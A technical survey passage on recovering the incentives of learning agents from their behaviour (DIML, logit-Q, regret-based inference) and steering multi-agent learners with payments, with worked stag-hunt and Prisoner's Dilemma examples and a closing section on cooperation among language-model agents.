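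The method assumes that agents follow a learning rule called logit-Q. Each agent $i$ keeps a score for every action. After each round $t$, in which the other agents took actions $a_{-i}(t)$, it updates all its scores:

$$Q_i^{t+1}(a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i^{t}(a) + \alpha\,u_i^\theta\big(a, a_{-i}(t)\big)$$

Here $u_i^\theta(a, a_{-i}(t))$ is the payoff that the agent would have received for action $a$, given what the others actually did. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly new payoffs replace old ones in the score. The agent then chooses its next action with probabilities

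$$\pi_i^{t+1}(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q_i^{t+1}(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q_i^{t+1}(b)}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A_i|}$$

where $|A_i|$ is the number of actions it can take. A high $\beta$ means that the agent nearly always takes the action with the best score, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of choices it makes completely at random.

The method can work without recorded payoffs because it can compute payoffs from a candidate mechanism, including the counterfactual payoffs for actions that the agent did not take. It holds the other agents' recorded actions fixed and evaluates the mechanism for each of agent $i$'s actions, which gives every payoff the learning rule needs. With four agents and five actions each, this takes 20 evaluations per round.

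DIML then replays the whole log under the candidate mechanism. It updates the scores round by round and notes the probability of each action that the agents actually took. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities measures how well the candidate explains the log:

$$\log p_\theta = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_i^{t+1}\big(a_i(t+1)\big)$$

Every step of the replay is differentiable, so the computer can calculate how a small change in $\theta$ would affect this sum through all the later updates. It adjusts $\theta$ to improve the sum and replays the log, repeating both steps until the sum stops improving.

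Suppose a courier chooses between districts A and B, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$, no random choices and scores that start at 0. Each of the other couriers makes the same choice every day. One candidate mechanism pays 2 more in A than in B, and another pays 4 more.

| Round | Recorded choice | Chance of A if it pays 2 more | Chance of A if it pays 4 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 73% | 88% |
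| 3 | B | 82% | 95% |
| 4 | A | 85% | 97% |

The three recorded choices have probability 0.73 × 0.18 × 0.85 = 0.11 if A pays 2 more, and 0.88 × 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.04 if it pays 4 more. The smaller difference fits the log better because a courier who could earn 4 more in A would rarely go to B in round 3.

Under the logit-Q rule, agents update the score of every action in every round, as if they always found out what reward the other actions would have brought. The independent learners in Leibo and colleagues' apple games update only the estimate for the action they took. A planner that applied the logit-Q rule to these learners would assume that they learn from rewards they never received.

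### What choices reveal about payoffs

An and Du prove what can be recovered in a simplified setting without memory, in which an agent responds directly to the others' current actions. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$, and $u(a)$ its payoff for doing so. With no random exploration, the proof takes two lines:

$$\frac{p(a)}{p(a')} = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{e^{\beta u(a')}} = e^{\beta\,(u(a)-u(a'))}$$

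$$u(a)-u(a') = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(a')}$$

If an agent takes action A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time, and $\beta = 1$, then A's reward is ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 higher than B's.

The payoffs themselves remain unknown. An agent would make the same choices if actions A and B had payoffs of 1 and 0 or of 101 and 100. The constant added to both payoffs can depend on the other agents' actions, but not on the agent's own. A researcher can make the numbers unique by requiring each agent's payoffs to average zero over its own actions, but this convention adds no information about the true payoffs.

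### The same behaviour with different welfare

This constant can determine whether an intervention helps or harms the group. Game 1 in the table is the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0. Game 2 adds 3 to each player's payoff whenever the other player defects.

| Payoffs to players 1 and 2 | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0, 4 | 3, 4 |
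| Both defect | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

In both games, a player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Agents with the logit-Q rule and the same starting scores therefore behave identically in the two games at every stage of learning. But when both players switch from cooperation to defection, their total payoff falls from 6 to 2 in game 1 and rises from 6 to 8 in game 2. A planner that sees only the agents' actions could predict exactly how a fine would reduce defection without knowing whether less defection is desirable.

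Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call this part of the payoffs the nonstrategic component. They show that it doesn't affect which outcomes are equilibria but strongly affects how good those equilibria are. Changing only this component can even make a game's Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, exactly the same as its equilibria.

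The problem arises with logs of people or firms, whose actions are often easier to record than their gains, but not with OBOE, whose logs include every player's rewards. A planner may not need many payoff records to solve the problem. If the differences are already known, one accurate record of an agent's payoff for each combination of the others' actions fixes the constant.

### How large a subsidy must be

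If the planner doesn't know $\beta$, it cannot recover even the size of the payoff differences. Suppose a commuter drives on 73% of days and takes the bus on the rest, and the planner wants an even split. If $\beta$ is 1 per euro, driving is worth 1 euro more than the bus, and a bus subsidy of 1 euro is enough. If $\beta$ is 0.1 per euro, driving is worth 10 euros more, and the subsidy must be 10 euros. Both values of $\beta$ predict the same behaviour without a subsidy.

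Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe this as a confusion between careful players with little at stake and careless players with a lot at stake. They assume a value for the overall size of the payoff parameters, which lets them estimate $\beta$ from the data. In a simulated game with 20 actions per player, they varied the assumed size from a tenth of the true size to ten times the true size. The estimates of how much each feature of an action mattered relative to the others stayed accurate throughout. However, the estimates of absolute payoffs are wrong by the same factor as the assumed size. A planner could use such estimates to decide what to subsidise, but not to set the amount of the subsidy.

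### The DIML experiments

An and Du tested their method on simulated agents in four settings. The first had four agents with five actions each, and a neural network with random weights determined the payoffs. The second and third had three agents with seven actions each, and the payoffs followed economic rules. In one, congestion lowered the payoffs of popular actions, and in the other, agents contributed to a public good with diminishing returns. The fourth had 40 to 300 agents with 10 to 40 actions, and an agent's payoff depended on its own action and on how many agents took each action.

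The researchers measured how far the recovered payoff differences were from the true ones. They also changed the agents' learning parameters $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$, simulated behaviour under the true and recovered mechanisms, and compared how often each combination of actions occurred.

With the random neural network, DIML did best on both measures. It beat a tabular method that estimates a separate payoff for each agent in each of the 625 joint actions, even though that method can represent any mechanism and used the same learning rule. A likely reason is that a network can generalise between similar joint actions, which a table cannot do.

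In the congestion and public-goods games, a method that was given the correct form of the payoff rule and estimated only its parameters recovered the payoff differences almost exactly. DIML performed competitively without being given the form. A planner that knows it is dealing with a congestion toll should therefore build the toll's form into the estimation.

In the games with many agents, DIML recovered the payoff differences with very small errors at every game size, but its predictions of joint behaviour became steadily worse as the number of agents grew. An and Du attribute this to the growing complexity of the joint behaviour, not to errors in the recovered incentives.

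DIML failed when it assumed the wrong learning parameters, such as a wrong value of $\beta$. With the random neural network, the errors grew during training, and the predictions for changed learners were far off in the economic games too. The simplified setting shows how this can happen even if the model fits the original data perfectly. If $\beta$ is really 1 and the reward for A is 1 higher than for B, a planner that assumes $\beta$ is 2 will conclude that the reward for A is only 0.5 higher.

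| | Actual share choosing A | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 73% | 73% |
| Agents' $\beta$ changes to 3, and the planner knows it | 95% | 82% |
| B receives a subsidy of 1 | 50% | 27% |

The two errors cancel in the original game, so a planner could not discover them by checking its predictions against more data from that game.

The experiments did not test the last row, where the mechanism changes and the learners stay the same, although this is the planner's usual question. An and Du did the reverse. If the recovered payoff differences are accurate and on the right scale, adding a known subsidy to them is straightforward. A change that leads agents into combinations of actions they never tried has effects that are harder to predict, because DIML recovers incentives reliably only where the agents have explored. All the data came from agents that followed the logit-Q rule,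 so the results show that the method works when the planner has the right family of learning rules, but not how often that is the case for people or for deep reinforcement learning agents.

### Payoffs without a known learning rule

Most earlier work assumes that the agents have finished learning, so it does not need to recover the learning rule. Inverse game theory looks for payoffs that would make the observed play an equilibrium, and multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning does the same for rewards in Markov games. Virk and colleagues, for instance, assume an equilibrium in which players are more likely to choose better actions but do not always do so. *MA-UITD* (2026) notes that, in Markov games where the players' interests are neither identical nor directly opposed, behaviour does not determine the rewards uniquely without further assumptions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*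 (2026) therefore aims for a reward function that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one. Real players are also rarely in exact equilibrium, so Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, choose the payoffs under which the players could have gained least by acting differently.

Another option is to assume only that agents learn reasonably well. An agent's regret is the average amount by which it could have done better with the best single action in hindsight. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) infers what advertising space is worth to bidders on the assumption that their regret is low, whatever rule they use to learn. Suppose that by always bidding high, a bidder would have won 0.2 more items per auction on average and paid 0.60 euros more. By always bidding low, it would have won 0.1 fewer and paid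 0.20 euros less. If an item is worth $v$ to the bidder and its regret is at most $r$, then

$$0.2v - 0.6 \le r \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 - 0.1v \le r$$

If the bidder has no regret, $v$ lies between 2 and 3 euros. If the bidder's regret is up to 0.10 euros, $v$ lies between 1 and 3.50 euros. Because the analyst knows the prices, these values are in euros and the problem of scale does not arise. The planner gets only a range for $v$ and learns nothing about how the bidder would adapt to a new auction.

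A planner allowed to pay agents can obtain a scale in the same way. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe that fixed records of behaviour often contain too little to determine what agents want. Raising the payment for an unpopular action until the agent begins to choose it fails to reveal what a learning agent wants, because its behaviour also depends on earlier payments and may respond late.

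Zhang and colleagues instead let the planner keep adjusting the payments to minimize the agent's total reward, while the agent learns to maximize it. In the long run, the average payments cancel out the differences in reward between the actions, so the planner can infer those differences from the payments. With several agents, the planner also sends them signals to study one agent at a time. The method works for any learning rule whose average regret shrinks towards zero. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and the number of rounds also grows with the number of joint actions. Even with payments, the planner learns only the differences in reward between an agent's own actions, so it still couldn't tell whether the players in the two dilemmas are better off when both defect.

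## Steering agents while they learn

A planner that uses payments to learn what agents want can also use payments to steer them towards a chosen joint behaviour while they learn. Unlike a one-time intervention such as removing a wall, steering lets the planner adjust each payment to the agents' latest response.

Two quantities measure how well it does. The steering gap is the difference between the best possible value of the social metric $M$ and its value under the policies the agents end up with. The steering cost is the total that the planner pays along the way. If steering lasts $T$ rounds, $\pi_{T+1}$ stands for the final policies and $c_t$ for the payments in round $t$, then

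$$\text{gap} = \max_{\pi} M(\pi) - M(\pi_{T+1}), \qquad \text{cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

The metric leaves out the payments, so the planner cannot close the gap simply by handing out money.

### A subsidy that can stop

In the stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which requires both of them, and gathering food alone. The table lists player 1's payoff first and uses the numbers from *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2025).

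| | Player 2 hunts | Player 2 gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 gathers | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Joint hunting and joint gathering are both equilibria, but the total payoff is 10 if both players hunt and only 4 if both gather. If the other player hunts with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $5p$ from hunting and $4p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 2p$ from gathering. Hunting is therefore better only if $p$ is above 2/3.

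Suppose both players start out hunting with probability $p = 0.4$. Hunting then pays 2 and gathering 2.8, so players who learn from their payoffs drift towards gathering, which leaves a steering gap of 6. To reverse the drift, the planner has to subsidise hunting by more than 0.8. The required subsidy falls as the players hunt more often and reaches zero at $p = 2/3$. Past that point the planner can stop paying, because the players will move to joint hunting by themselves.

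It is easy to misjudge how the size of the subsidy affects its total cost. Suppose the planner pays a subsidy of $s$ to players who hunt and stops as soon as $p$ passes 2/3. If both players follow the replicator dynamics, $p$ changes at the rate $p(1-p)(3p - 2 + s)$ while the subsidy is paid.

| Subsidy for hunting | Time to reach 2/3 | Total paid to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | 0.37 |
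| 1 | 2.2 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.73 |

The subsidy of 0.5 is wasted money. The subsidy of 2 costs less in total than the subsidy of 1 because the planner pays it for a much shorter time. We could work this out only because we knew the payoffs, the players' current behaviour and how they respond to a subsidy.

### Estimating the response from a few observations

Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, assume that the planner knows the payoffs but not how the players respond. Their method, SIAR-MPC, extends SIAR, which recovers a learning rule from a brief observation. The speed at which the players' strategies $x$ change now depends on the incentives $\omega$ as well, so that $\dot x = f(x,\omega)$. The method has four steps:

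1. Offer small random incentives for a short time, and record the strategies, the incentives and the speed of change at a few moments.
2. Fit a polynomial $p(x,\omega)$ to these records, with SIAR's constraints in force for every incentive the planner might use.
3. With the polynomial as a forecast, find the incentives for the next $N$ steps that bring the players closest to the target $x^*$ without being large or erratic.
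4. Apply the first of these incentives, observe the players again, and return to step 3.

Steps 3 and 4 are a standard technique from engineering, model predictive control. At each decision the planner minimises

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N}\lVert x_n - x^*\rVert^2 + k_1\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\lVert\omega_n\rVert^2 + k_2\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert\omega_n-\omega_{n-1}\rVert^2$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ set the weight on small incentives and on steady ones. Because the planner observes the players again before each decision, its forecasts have to be accurate only for the next $N$ steps.

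The researchers tested the method on a stag hunt that pays each player 4 for joint hunting, 1 for hunting alone and 3 for gathering. The threshold is again 2/3. The simulated players followed the replicator dynamics, and the planner could add at most 2 to a payoff. In one run, the players started with hunting probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. After four observations and a short check of the forecasts, SIAR-MPC brought them to joint hunting by about time 8.

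Canyakmaz and colleagues then repeated the test from 100 starting points and compared three ways of modelling the players, using the same planning technique for each. The final error is the distance between a player's final probability of hunting and the target of 1.

| Model of the players | Average final error | Accumulated cost of the incentives |
|---|---|---|
| SIAR with incentives | 0.0002 | 50 |
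| Neural network, penalised for breaking SIAR's constraints | 0.66 | 1,090 |
| SINDy, without those constraints | 0.78 | 1,270 |

The two competing methods mostly failed, and their incentives cost more than 20 times as much, probably because the players seldom reached the point where the incentives could stop.

The stag hunt with replicator dynamics suits SIAR because that learning rule is a polynomial. Over 50 stag hunts with random payoffs, SIAR-MPC's average final error rose to 0.18, but the other methods' errors were still above 0.5. In matching pennies, where the goal was for both players to show heads half the time, SIAR-MPC's error was 0.10 even with 50 observations, so a player might still show heads 40% or 60% of the time. The neural network's error was about 0.20 and SINDy's was about 0.28.

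Matching pennies is harder for two reasons. The players in this test followed a learning rule that is not a polynomial, so SIAR could only approximate it. The target equilibrium is also harder to hold because players near it tend to keep circling it, whereas players near joint hunting move the rest of the way on their own.

Chaos was less of a problem. In a chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors, the average final error was at most 0.005. Nobody can forecast such a game far ahead, but the planner doesn't need to because it keeps correcting its course.

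As in the tests of SIAR, the players were simulated, and the planner knew their payoffs and probabilities. All of these experiments had two players, and Canyakmaz and colleagues leave larger groups to future work.

### When several learning rules are possible

Huang and colleagues also assume known payoffs, but they give the planner a list of learning rules that the agents might follow. The agents are Markovian, which here means that their next policies depend only on their current policies and current rewards:

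$$\pi_{t+1} \sim f(\,\cdot \mid \pi_t,\ r + u_t)$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward and $u_t$ is the planner's payment in round $t$. The assumption suits people who rely mostly on recent experience, as many do according to behavioural research the paper cites. It excludes an agent that distrusts the planner for stopping a payment long ago, unless the agent's current policy reflects that distrust.

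The planner has only one attempt, because it can't ask real agents to forget what they have learned and start again. It can, however, practise as often as it likes on simulations of each rule on its list $\mathcal{F}$. From this practice it looks for the steering strategy $\psi$ that does best on average over the list:

$$\max_{\psi}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathbb{E}_{\psi,f}\left[\beta\, M(\pi_{T+1}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right]$$

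The number $\beta$ sets how much the planner values a good outcome relative to the payments. The planner's strategy can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the planner can start cautiously and change the payments once the agents' responses point to one rule.

The gap under one rule can be larger than the average, but only by a limited amount, because the gap is never negative. If the average gap over two rules is at most 0.005, the gap under either rule is at most 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\beta$, the best strategy has a small gap under every rule on the list, provided that some strategy achieves an even smaller one. They also prove that no other strategy improves the cost or the gap under one rule without making something worse under another.

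Both results assume that the agents' true learning rule is on the list. If it isn't, the planner will settle on the listed rule that fits best, with no guarantee about the effect of its payments.

#### Keeping track of beliefs

When there are only a few possible learning rules, the planner can update each rule's probability after every response and base its payments on these probabilities. Suppose the agents' learning rate varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 0.3, and its mean is 0.7 under one rule and 1.0 under a second. An observed rate of 1.0 is 1.65 times as likely under the second rule, so the planner's belief in that rule rises from 50% to 62%. After ten such observations, it is above 99%.

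Huang and colleagues tested this case in the stag hunt from 25 starting points. They compared the belief-based strategy with two others, one designed for slow learners (a mean rate of 0.7) and one for fast learners (1.0). A run counted as a success if the final gap was at most 0.01.

| Strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
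| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Based on beliefs | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Guessing wrong does the most harm when the agents are slower than the planner thinks. The belief-based strategy avoids most of that harm and saves about a quarter of the cost when the agents turn out to be fast. But if both types are equally likely, treating every agent as slow succeeds 99.5% of the time at an average cost of 9.4, while the belief-based strategy succeeds 93% of the time at an average cost of 8.3. In this experiment, a planner that cares mainly about reaching the target would do better to treat every agent as slow.

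#### Exploring before exploiting

These calculations become impractical when the list of rules is long. The planner instead uses the first rounds to choose payments that best distinguish between the rules. It then picks the most likely rule and steers for the remaining rounds as if that rule were certainly correct.

The test for this approach had ten agents with two actions, A and B, and the planner benefited only if all ten chose A. Each agent initially chose A a third of the time. Some agents were "avaricious", meaning they learned more slowly if the planner paid them more than a threshold of 0.25 or 0.75, which prolonged the payments. The rest learned at a stable speed. Each agent could be one of three types, so the list contained $3^{10}$ = 59,049 possible rules.

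The types behave identically while the payments are small, so a planner can tell them apart only by paying a lot. It can pay at most 1 for an action, so an agent that chooses A a third of the time expects at most 0.33 from payments for A alone, which is too little to test the threshold of 0.75. To test the threshold at the start, the planner must also pay for B, the action it wants to discourage.

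The planner identified nearly every agent's type within 30 rounds when it planned its exploration, but needed more than 300 rounds with random payments like those in SIAR-MPC. When both versions steered after 30 rounds of exploration, the planned version had a much smaller gap. Its gap and cost were also close to those of a planner that knew the types from the start. However, the random version adapts SIAR-MPC to this setting and is not the original method, and the agents seem designed to show the weakness of small random payments.

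If, for any two rules on the list, there is always a payment that makes them lead to clearly different behaviour, the number of exploration rounds grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. For an error probability of 1%, a list of 59,049 rules then takes about three times as many rounds as a list of two.

In another experiment, the planner could not see the agents' policies. Two agents with image-recognition networks played a stag hunt on a small grid, and the planner based its payments on their recent moves. They learned to hunt the stag with steering, but hunted hares without it. This shows that a planner can steer agents without seeing their policies, but it may still need a good simulation of how they learn, because this one had trained its strategy on agents that learned in the same way.

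### Agents that only avoid regret

A planner may know too little about its agents to write such a list. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that each agent's average regret shrinks towards zero. The planner knows the payoffs and a bound on the regret, and wants to steer the agents to a particular equilibrium.

It does so by insuring each agent against the others. An agent that plays its part in the equilibrium gets a small bonus, plus a large compensation if another agent fails to do the same. In the stag hunt, the payments could look like this:

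| | Other player hunts | Other player gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for hunting | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Hunting, including the payment | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Gathering | 4 | 2 |

Hunting is now better whatever the other player does, so an agent that keeps gathering builds up regret. Once both players hunt, the planner no longer pays compensation, only the bonus of 0.5. The longer the planner intends to steer, the smaller it can make the bonus, so the average payment per round approaches zero.

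The total payment still has to grow without limit. With a fixed budget, the players could accept each tempting offer until the money ran out and then gather forever. The low-regret assumption is too weak to rule this out, because gathering is the best response to a player who gathers, so the players would have little regret. Under the replicator dynamics, a total of about 1 per player was enough, because those players always move towards whichever action currently pays more.

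The guaranteed convergence is also slow. Suppose two players each have payoffs between 0 and 1 and a regret of at most $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. The theorem then limits both the average payment and the distance from the target to about $5.7/T^{1/4}$. This limit reaches 0.1 after about ten million rounds, and halving it takes 16 times as many. Zhang, Farina and colleagues did not try to make the constants small, so steering may be much faster in practice.

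In games with several moves, the planner may see what the players did but not what they would have done in other situations. Halving the limit then takes 256 times as many rounds, and the largest payment in a single round must grow with $T$. If the target requires the players to randomise, as in matching pennies, payments that vanish on average are not always enough. In those cases, the planner must also recommend actions to the players. The guarantees cover only the average over all rounds, so the players could still gather in the last round, which would be a failure by Huang and colleagues' definition of the gap.

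Zhang, Chen and colleagues extend this approach to a planner that does not know the agents' payoffs in advance. The planner first uses payments to learn them, then chooses a target and steers the agents towards it, adding a little to each payment to cover its estimation errors. It may also choose a target that requires permanent payments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, each player gains 1 by defecting, so the planner must pay each about 1 per round to keep both cooperating. This raises their total payoff before payments from 2 to 6 and costs 2, which is worthwhile if the planner values an extra point for the players as much as a point of its own money.

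The planner must know how much it values each outcome. If it values the players' welfare, it cannot work out those values from the payments alone. If an agent's regret can reach $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, no method can guarantee learning payoffs between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 in fewer than 2,500 rounds. The smallest total payment that suffices grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Steering can be impossible without payments. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study a planner that is one of two players and can influence the other only through its own moves. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any strategy the planner uses, some no-regret learner makes the planner fall short in one of the two games, by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Steering becomes possible if the planner knows enough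 about the learning rule, for instance that a learner with two actions always moves towards a higher payoff.

### What experiments reveal that untouched logs do not

None of these methods works from records of agents left alone.

| Method | What the planner knows in advance | What it does to the real agents |
|---|---|---|
| Canyakmaz and colleagues | Payoffs | Offers small random incentives, then planned ones |
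| Huang and colleagues | Payoffs and a list of learning rules | Learns the rule from their responses to payments |
| Zhang, Farina and colleagues | Payoffs and a bound on regret | Pays by a formula, without estimating how they learn |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | A bound on regret | Learns the payoffs through payments and signals |

Suppose that players in the stag hunt treat a subsidy of $s$ as if it were worth $ks$, perhaps because they doubt that the planner will pay. Their probability of hunting, $p$, then changes at the rate $p(1-p)(3p - 2 + ks)$. In logs without subsidies, $s$ is always zero and $k$ has no effect, so $k = 1$ and $k = 0.5$ fit equally well. But to make hunting more common when $p = 0.4$, the planner has to pay more than 0.8 if $k = 1$ and more than 1.6 if $k = 0.5$. Trying a subsidy of 1 at that point would distinguish the two values, because the players would hunt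 more often if $k = 1$ and less often if $k = 0.5$.

This is a lack of overlap in incentives rather than in walls. A planner can skip the experiment if it assumes that $k = 1$, meaning that agents value a subsidy as much as any other reward. The assumption is reasonable when the agent is a program and the planner adds the subsidy directly to its reward, but less reasonable for people.

Logs that contain past subsidies are not always enough either, because a hidden common cause, such as an expected decline in hunting, may have prompted the subsidies. SIAR-MPC avoids this problem by choosing its first incentives at random. But small random incentives show only how players respond to small incentives. A planner that never paid an avaricious agent more than its threshold would have no evidence that a larger payment slows the agent down.

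A planner can sometimes use an experiment that somebody else has already run. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Douyin's logs to learn offline how large an incentive to show. The company had deliberately randomized the incentives around their usual level, separately for each request. The range of this variation limits which incentives the logs can support. The researchers then tested the chosen policies online.

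### Steering groups of language models

Agents built on language models may respond to a subsidy differently from agents that maximise their own reward. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the models' written reasoning took other agents' payoffs into account. The paper therefore describes each agent as if it cared about its own payoff, the others' payoffs and the distance between their actions. When the agents are alike, they tend towards the outcome with the highest total payoff.

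Such concern for others can make a subsidy unnecessary. Suppose each player in the stag hunt gives the other's payoff a weight $w$ relative to its own. By hunting instead of gathering at $p = 0.4$, a player lowers its own average payoff by 0.8 but raises the other's by 3.2. If $w$ is above 0.25, the players will move towards hunting without a subsidy. SIAR would be wrong about these players, because it assumes that agents move towards whatever gives them a higher payoff.

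*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) notes that earlier tests left open how sensitive language models are to changes in incentives within the same game. It also considers whether this sensitivity depends on the model or on the language in which the agents interact. A planner should therefore measure how its own models respond rather than use an estimate from other models. *CoopEval* (2026) provides a benchmark for mechanisms meant to sustain cooperation between such agents.

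With language models, "steering" can also mean changing a model's internal activity instead of its incentives. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies an internal mechanism that suppresses equilibrium play and shows how to control it. Steering one agent towards equilibrium play made it more exploitative, and a single agent of this kind was enough to make cooperation in a group collapse. Payments that a planner has tested only on cooperative models could therefore stop working once one agent of a different kind joins the group.
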